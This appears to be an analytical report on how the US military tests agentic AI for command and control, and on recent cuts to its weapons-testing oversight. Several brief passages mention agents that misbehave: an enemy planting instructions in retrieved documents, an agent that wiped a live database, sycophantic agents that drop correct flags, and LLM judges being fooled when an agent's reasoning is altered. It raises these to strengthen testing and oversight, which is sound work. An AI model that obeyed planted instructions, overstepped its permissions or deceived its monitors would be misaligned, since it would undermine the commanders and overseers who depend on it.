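On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the second of seven priority AI projects. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are building it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The agents will not select or strike targets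 on their own.

The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gives no method, standard or result. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that by mid-August the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and had not commented on their status. In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue.

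### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence current methods could give in these systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test behind each practice, and found eight, which fall into four groups.

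Richard and colleagues use the assurance case as their framework. It has three parts: a claim, such as that an agent gives commanders sound options; evidence from testers, such as 200 successful exercises; and an argument for why success in the exercises should carry over to war. They conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument. Testers can follow every procedure and record every result correctly and still have little basis for predicting how the fielded agent will behave.

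*Specifiability* is the group of assumptions that testers can describe a system's actions, inputs and connections in advance. Testers normally sort similar cases into classes and test an example from each. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent recommends how to reassign units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester might put them in one class and check only the harmless one.

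An agent can also choose its own inputs. In a naval scenario, the agent decides which ships and aircraft to query to fill gaps in its picture of the area. If testers jam one radar, the agent may consult different sources, making it hard to tell whether the jamming or the new information changed the result. An enemy could also plant instructions in a document that the agent retrieves, and a language model may follow them as if they came from its user.

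The number of connections also grows. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems and the Pentagon was adding supply and budget data.

*Stability* covers the assumptions that repeated tests give comparable results, that the results stay valid, and that the system keeps pursuing the same objective. Two staffs that give a planning agent identical information may receive different options, although neither has made a mistake, because a small difference at an early step can lead to a different plan. A changed objective is harder to notice. An agent that moves a task up its list may be responding to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and the revised list would look the same in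 both cases.

*Composability* is the assumption that testing the parts of a system helps to predict how the whole will behave. In another scenario, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different troop positions and times. Testing each agent separately could not reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests. The attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time by combining the models.

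*Supervisability* is the assumption that a person can understand the system and intervene in time. When an agent reassigns units continuously, the number of proposals an officer has to check depends on how many the agent produces. Officers approve more proposals when the agent is good, but also when they have stopped looking, so a 98 per cent approval rate is poor evidence of either. Testers can insert 20 unsound proposals without warning, as with false tracks on a Patriot screen. This distinguishes an officer who is supervising the agent and rejects 18 of them from one who is mostly approving whatever appears and rejects three.

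The study by Richard and colleagues is better evidence of what the public record lacks than of how well any particular agent performs, because they tested no system and inferred the effects of agents from published descriptions. Secret programmes may already use better methods. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the remedies they discuss have never been tried in command and control. They name supervisability as a problem but do not assess how to solve it, because that requires experiments with people and a stable measure of the agent's performance.

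### Fifty steps that are each 99 per cent reliable

An image classifier gives one answer for each picture, so testers can count the correct answers. An agent preparing an option for a commander may search for reports, compare dates, convert coordinates, estimate flight times and write a recommendation. A score for the final answer does not show how the agent reached it. An agent that relied on a five-year-old record could still give the right location if nothing had moved, and testers would mark it correct. Testers could score each step instead, but those scores would not show how often the whole task succeeds.

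Take an invented task of 50 steps. The agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60 per cent.

For the whole task to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable, and showing that takes thousands of trials without a failure.

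Real agents can correct mistakes, and their errors may be related. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Invented assumption | Calculation | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no recovery | 0.99⁵⁰ | 60% |
| The agent repairs 80% of its errors before they matter | 0.998⁵⁰ | 90% |
| All errors fall in the 10% of runs where the agent misreads the order, and it then gets 10% of steps wrong | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ | 90% |
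| Reliability falls to 97% after step 25 | 0.99²⁵ × 0.97²⁵ | 36% |

In the third row the average step is still 99 per cent reliable, but the task succeeds more often because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. With an average of 99 per cent per step and no recovery, the task can succeed in anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent of runs. The rate is 50 per cent when no run contains more than one error, because the errors then spoil as many runs as possible. It is 99 per cent when the agent gets every step wrong in one run out of a hundred and makes no errors in the others.

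Experiments on civilian tasks have found success rates both above and below those expected if failures were independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of dependent requests to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of segments when they were tested separately. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35 per cent of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7 per cent. Part of the difference came from the grading, which ignored some errors in the middle of a chain. In addition, a model that handled the early segments of a simulated setting usually handled the later ones, so successes were not independent.

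*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' average accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that they seldom detected their first mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that difficult tasks may explain part of this pattern, since they cause both early and later mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model", meaning a starting point for comparison and not an established law.

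Testers should therefore run whole tasks at the length the military intends to use, because a short trial can greatly overstate an agent's reliability on longer tasks. According to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a constant failure rate over the course of a task fitted data from early 2025 models fairly well. Under that pattern, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. Testers should also count runs rather than steps, because the steps within one run, like video frames from one flight, are not independent trials.

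### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that tests might support, if the methods mature:

| Group | Claims that testers could try to support |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent has a defined mission; reviewers can recognise unsafe steps behind an acceptable answer; software checks dangerous actions against rules before they take effect |
| Stability | Testers can separate real changes from normal variation and find their cause; corrections reach everything that depends on the corrected information |
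| Composability | Testers can measure how the combined agents differ from the separate ones, observe the messages between them, trace errors to their origin, and detect new capabilities or goals |

Suppose an AI agent compares each record on an existing target list with recent imagery reports and flags any that may be out of date. It covers only fixed sites in one region, and it cannot add, rank or delete targets. Testers could plant 100 outdated records among 2,000, then count how many of them the agent flags and how many false alarms it raises. The mission is narrow enough for experts to establish the correct answers beforehand, which they could not do for a mission such as "give the commander good options".

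Developers of self-driving cars limit their claims in a similar way. They state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work, then sample test scenarios from that range. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to list, particularly because an enemy tries to change them. An enemy might plant false imagery reports, for example, so the test needs a team that does the same.

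Reviewers can also judge the agent's sequence of actions by checking that it opened the newest image, used the right coordinates and compared the right dates. An agent might flag a record without opening any image, because a nearby place name contains the word "school". The flag may be correct, but the agent will miss a school that has no such name nearby.

Reading every action takes time, so developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded runs contain an unsafe step, and the judge finds 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Reviewers then read 140 runs instead of 1,000, but they never see five of the unsafe ones. Richard and colleagues cite research in which no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to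 90 per cent. Judges are useful for deciding what people should read first, but they are too unreliable to certify an agent.

Limits enforced by ordinary software are easier to test. The record-checking agent needs permission to read the target list but not to change it, and a program outside the language model can block every attempt to change it. Testers can try each forbidden action, and they can hide instructions in a report to see whether the block holds. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an industry editor who says an agent at one company wiped a live database. Such a block could have prevented that. But it can enforce only rules that a program can check, so it can't ensure that the agent flags the right records.

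Finally, testers can repeat a task from the same starting point and measure how much the results vary. Suppose two agents each examine 20 difficult records ten times, and each gets 160 of the 200 answers right. The first agent is always right on 16 records and always wrong on four, while the second is right eight times out of ten on every record. Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise the second agent's accuracy from 80 to about 94 per cent, if its errors are independent. It would not improve the first agent's accuracy, but testers could find out what the four records have in common and exclude such records from that agent's mission.

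Variation between runs also affects comparisons between versions. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this normal variation. With only one trial of each version, the worse one could easily score higher.

Testers should also vary the user's request. O'Brien (2025) lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, among the problems to probe in military tests of language models. A tester could submit the same record twice, once with a note that the commander considers the site a valid target. If the note makes the agent drop a correct flag, its agreement can't serve as a check on the commander.

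### Evidence that expires

Many agents save notes for later use. This helps them with long tasks, but it also gradually makes the agent in service different from the one that testers examined. In the study's naval scenario, an agent keeps the picture of the area up to date from watch to watch. It passes on its own inferences without separating them from what the sensors observed, so an officer on the third watch may mistake a guess the agent made during the first for a confirmed sighting.

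The software has not changed, so a rule requiring new tests after each software update would not apply. The agent that checks target records could go wrong in the same way. If an analyst dismisses a flag because a shadow caused it, the agent may save a note about shadows and later ignore a new fence that looks like a shadow.

Erasing the notes each night would keep that agent close to its tested state, probably with little loss of usefulness, because it can examine each record afresh. The naval agent would lose much of its value if its notes were erased, since its job is to preserve what earlier watches learned. For such agents, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the tested version, including its original memory, and regularly giving the copy and the agent in use the same live information.

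Suppose two frozen copies normally disagree on 6 per cent of cases, and staff find that the agent in service disagrees with a frozen copy on 15 cases out of 100. If the true rate were still 6 per cent, 15 or more disagreements would occur less than once in a thousand such comparisons, assuming the cases are independent. The agent has almost certainly changed, but it may have learned something useful, so staff still have to examine the 15 cases and decide which version was right.

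Another test checks whether staff can correct the agent. Testers give it a false report, let it work for a day and then withdraw the report. By then the agent may have copied the information into summaries and passed it to other agents. If its recommendations still depend on the report the next morning, deleting the original did not correct the agent.

Richard and colleagues argue that officials should set conditions under which test evidence expires and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the record-checking agent, the evidence might expire after 60 days, when someone connects a new data source, or when disagreement with the frozen copy passes a set level, whichever comes first. American guidance gives limited help in choosing such conditions. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary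 AI programme through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance, although supplementary documents filled some of the gaps.

Replacing an agent's language model immediately invalidates most earlier test evidence. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks. It also aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release. An agent's permissions may still work after a change of model, because separate software enforces them, but testers would have to measure its judgement and how much its behaviour varies again.

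### Restricting what testers cannot assess

One response is to keep agents out of roles where an undetected error could kill people and nobody can produce adequate test evidence. The Pentagon's main assurance is that commanders remain in charge. Richard and colleagues point out that until criteria for effective supervision exist, this commitment rests on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator can catch mistakes. Restrictions are also easier to verify than good judgement. For example, it is much easier to confirm that an agent has no access to the list of approved strikes than to show that it ranks targets well.

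Some restrictions of this kind have come from outside the military. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. IBTimes UK reports that Democrats in Congress want a law against AI making life-and-death choices in war. Neither limit would clearly cover an agent that only recommends targets, though an officer who approves nearly all of its recommendations may add little protection.

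Defenders of wider use reply that the military has never fully tested its human staffs either, and that keeping the old methods also carries risks. Stanley told a September conference that the way the Pentagon had always worked was "the most risky course of action". If the Minab strike did result from an old record, an agent that checked such records might have helped to prevent it. Monitoring after deployment can also produce evidence that no earlier trial could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for making repeated measurement of AI a formal part of defence testing. The military could first run an agent alongside its staff without acting on the output, then let it advise while people check everything, and widen its role only as the results justify it.

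The reply is persuasive where people can discover an error before it does harm. An analyst can dismiss a false flag within minutes by opening the image. Outdated records that the agent misses are more dangerous, because staff may stop checking the records it does not flag. Suppose the agent finds 80 per cent of outdated records and the staff find 60 per cent on their own. Together they would find 92 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 80 per cent if the staff rely on the agent alone. Monitoring would have to include regular human checks of unflagged records.

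The same reply is much weaker for an agent that proposes or ranks targets at the pace of the Iran campaign. Damage assessments can take days and may never reveal that a strike hit the wrong people. At an average of 342 targets a day, a fault that took a week to discover could affect about 2,400 targets. Monitoring also depends on staff who can do it, and a defence intelligence official told Defense One that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge and governing them all would be nearly impossible. Until the Pentagon can show that its officers reject bad proposals at wartime speed, the public evidence supports using agents to check targets but not to choose them.

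## The US decision to field AI faster with fewer test requirements

In 2025 and 2026 the US government cut the staff who oversee weapons tests and told the military to adopt AI faster. The policy appears in a May 2025 memo on the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), a January 2026 AI strategy, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum. It rests on the claim that use in the field can supply much of the evidence that testers previously gathered before a system was fielded. That is sometimes true, depending on what the users record.

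### The cuts at the test office

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. In a video that DefenseScoop reported, he said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster".

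Published figures for the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff in all. The office had 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, according to totals from the staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Space and strategic warfare went from three posts to nine over those months. Land warfare, which had 19 before the order, had five.

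The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), which counts the programmes differently, reports that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle.

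Even with the shorter list, the office has more programmes per civilian post than it did before the order. The ratio was about two before the order and nearly six just after it, and would be just under four with 45 posts and 173 programmes. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff.

### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

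Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Because the law requires operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production, the board cannot waive that step. It could apparently waive much of the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, because many of those rules are department policy. Such policies matter more for AI software than for aircraft, because a licensed language model has no production line and a law that holds back full production does little to delay its use. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

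Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Whether testing can be finished in that time depends on how low an error rate it must show and how many people do it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of a model's answers contain a dangerous error, testers must check 299 answers and find no such error. If an expert needs half an hour per answer, that is roughly a month's work for one person. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 answers without a dangerous error, or a month's work for nine or ten people.

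The deadline is therefore achievable for a narrow task if the test cases are ready before the model arrives. But it leaves little time to train crews on the new model and test them with it, and the work has to be repeated for the next model.

The strategy's measures of success are also a problem. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to track how quickly it deploys systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission effect. He did not ask for an error rate, although the office could include one in its definition of mission effect. Heavy use is weak evidence of quality, because crews may trust a tool too much.

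### The June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". Under assurance, they must carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

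The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is stricter than an operating envelope, which covers only conditions that testers have examined. Nobody can list every condition outside the envelope, so testers could at best show that a system fails safely in the conditions they try.

Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and plan an AI test range. They had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It is unclear from the public record whether they met these deadlines, and the methods may stay classified.

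The memorandum requires the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to produce the test methods. But no single office has to check that the systems in use pass them, and the test range depends on Congress providing funds. Kane and Chaudhry slightly overstate the problem when they object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it.

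### The case for fielding sooner

Delay also harms people. While testers examine a better drone detector, drones continue to get past the old one. An enemy that updates its software every month also gains an advantage over a military that takes years to approve a change.

Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the test office, DOT&E, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". He plans to use evidence from a system's whole life, including contractors' tests and operational use of early versions. He also wants developers to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early and cost less to correct.

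The war in Ukraine supports this argument. Project Maven's recognition models improved there after retraining on images from the war, which no American range could have provided beforehand. Hegseth's strategy calls for doing this on a larger scale, with feedback "within days not years".

Several critics of the policy accept part of the argument. Kane and Chaudhry write that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon bring testers in earlier, test in repeated rounds and gather users' views throughout. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

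A simple calculation shows when fielding at once is the better choice. Suppose that four drones a month get past a base's present defences. A new detector would cut this to two if it works as promised, but raise it to eight if it does not suit local conditions. Testing would take three months. Fielding a good detector now saves six drones over that period. Fielding a bad one costs four extra drones a month until staff notice and go back to the old method. If *p* is the chance that the detector is bad and *d* is the number of months before anyone notices, the two choices are equal when

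6(1 − *p*) = 4*dp*, which gives *p* = 6 / (6 + 4*d*).

| Time to notice a bad detector | Field at once if the chance that it is bad is below |
|---|---|
| One week | 86% |
| One month | 60% |
| Three months | 33% |

The case for speed depends heavily on how well the military monitors what it has fielded. If staff would notice within a week that a drone detector was failing, they should field even one that will probably fail, but if noticing would take three months, they should be much more confident in it first. Staff usually notice when a drone gets through, but a strike on the wrong building may go unrecognised for months.

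### What the auditors found

GAO's report of June 2026 is the main evidence against the cuts. Its most quoted finding is that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The finding came from the test office's action officers, who assess individual programmes and told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Their account is credible, but they also have an interest in the size of their office. The finding is about risk and is not a count of defective weapons.

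Other findings are easier to verify. When contractor support stopped, the staff lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. The office also lost secure rooms it needed for work on classified programmes.

The test office also oversees only a small share of programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding that bypasses many of the usual steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee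 such programmes.

The department has said little in reply, giving GAO only technical comments on the draft. In June the test office was still analysing its workload. Quade's annual report, which came out earlier, states that the office has "maintained its objectivity and independence". GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, followed in October 2026 and examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. At that time, the office running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

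Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing the audit, reports that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. People in four parts of the department said meetings could have helped solve problems they had during those months. The council has met again since, but still has no charter. The lapse began before Hegseth took office, so his policy cannot explain all of it. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define how the council works and to deal with the staff shortage.

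GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three of the ten were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. These selected cases cannot show how common that uncertainty is across all 378. But a military that fields systems early needs monitoring to find the faults that testing would have found.

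The people responsible for speed and for safety also report to the same official. In August 2025 the department had its AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Five months later Hegseth put that under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. This lets one person weigh both aims, but nothing guarantees that an independent official will hear about a waiver that testers opposed.

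### The test reports that left the public website

DOT&E has published unclassified annual reports for decades. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the department had removed all of them from the office's website by 31 July 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports that readers now need a Pentagon access card to read them.

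An official said the department removed the reports because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The department called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security, according to POGO, the watchdog group that sued for the F-35 comparison. The concern is reasonable, because even if a single report may reveal little, a program that reads forty years of them could find the same weak radar or missing spare part in several weapons.

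Removing the old reports does little about this, however, because anyone interested could already have copied them. On 17 August, POGO found that the files were still available on the department's website through direct links, and it posted its own copies. Withholding future reports would protect more, but it would also hide more from people outside government. For example, the public learned from an unclassified DOT&E report that testers examined only one Patriot battery at a time.

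Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires the department to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, which it could do without putting the report online. Defense News writes that the law also requires online publication. Delaying publication, or releasing a summary without technical details, would address part of the security concern and still let outsiders check whether a weapon had passed.

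### What Congress requires by 2028

Congress has set its own timetable for assessing military AI. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a database of AI laws, gives the Pentagon four deadlines:

| Deadline | What the department must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team to assess AI models | No public confirmation |
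| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on each type of AI use | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard assessment framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it | Not yet due |

The department must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. The framework must include standards of performance, test procedures, documentation and a limit on how long a validation lasts. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. These requirements would fill gaps, since the Pentagon's AI test manual leaves out generative AI.

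The law also has weaknesses. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A targeting tool with 40 users would not qualify, however much harm its errors could do, although an office chatbot with thousands of users could. The law does not require an assessment before a system enters service or a comparison with the people or software it replaces, and it does not state what happens if a system fails.

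The team's membership also favours the organisations that build and buy AI. The head of the Pentagon's AI office leads the team, and the law names representatives of technology offices, military commands and buyers. The law does not name DOT&E, although the defence secretary may add other members. Adding DOT&E would give the team at least one member whose job does not depend on fielding systems quickly.

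The 2028 deadline fits poorly with the 30-day goal. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, the military will receive about eight versions between the January 2026 strategy and that deadline. An assessment of one version is weak evidence about the next, so the framework will need short tests that staff can repeat with every release.

Congress also tried to protect the people who do the testing. Section 904 of the same act requires the defence secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross contend that the department is not complying. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes another section, which requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams that attack the military's own networks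 during operational tests.

### When field use counts as a test

Staged fielding means giving a system to a few users first and widening its use as results come in. It counts as a test only if the results could show that the system should not be fielded more widely. Staff therefore have to decide before the first stage what they will record and which result would stop the fielding.

| What staff should record | Mistake it helps to prevent |
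|---|---|
| Every use, including those where the system reported nothing | Counting only the cases that people remember |
| The exact version of the model, its settings and its data sources | Adding up results from different systems |
| Place, weather, sensor and enemy activity | Hiding a bad condition in a good average |
| The system's answer and the person's final decision, separately | Crediting the software with a correction that a person made |
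| What proved to be true, and how staff found out | Treating an accepted answer as a correct one |
| Results from similar units that do not have the system yet | Mistaking a quiet month for an improvement |

The fifth item is the hardest, because nobody marks answers right or wrong in a war. Users' error reports are a poor substitute. Suppose an intelligence tool gives 1,000 answers and users report 12 errors. The error rate appears to be 1.2 per cent, but if users notice only one error in ten, it is really 12 per cent. Staff could estimate the true rate by thoroughly checking 100 of the answers, chosen at random. If they found 12 errors, the true rate would probably be between 6 and 20 per cent.

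Crews also choose when to use a tool. If they use it for clear images and ignore it in fog, its record will look good but include almost no cases in fog. Staff should therefore run it in the background on a random sample of cases where crews did not use it.

Hurried programmes usually leave out a comparison between units that have the system and units that do not, but delivering it in random order can provide one. For example, if 12 headquarters are to get planning software, four in each of three months, officials can draw lots for the order. They can then compare four headquarters that have the software with eight that do not in the first month, and eight with four in the second. In each month, all 12 face the same season and the same phase of the war. If the most eager headquarters went first instead, the software could appear to help because their staffs were better. When there is not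 enough equipment for everyone at the start, drawing lots adds almost no delay, since some headquarters would have to wait anyway.

Staff also have to limit how many chances a system gets to pass, because a bad one may eventually pass by luck. Suppose a bad system has a 5 per cent chance of passing each weekly check, and officials expand its use the first time it passes. Over ten independent weekly checks, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Staff should fix the number of checks in advance or make each one stricter.

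Field use is a bad way to measure rare and deadly errors, even with perfect records. If the real error rate is one in a thousand, the 2,995 uses needed to test for it will produce about three errors. In live use, those could be three attacks on friendly troops, whereas they would harm nobody in a simulator or with the system running silently beside the existing staff. The military should look for these errors before fielding and use service data mainly to find faults that people can notice and reverse in time.

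Testing systems after they enter service also takes staff. If reviewers checked 100 random outputs a month from each of the department's 378 reported uses of AI, at five minutes each, they would need 3,150 hours a month, or about 20 people working full time. Complicated outputs would take much longer. The units that use the systems could do most of the checking, but an independent reviewer would still have to check a sample of their work, and the test office now has far fewer people to do it.
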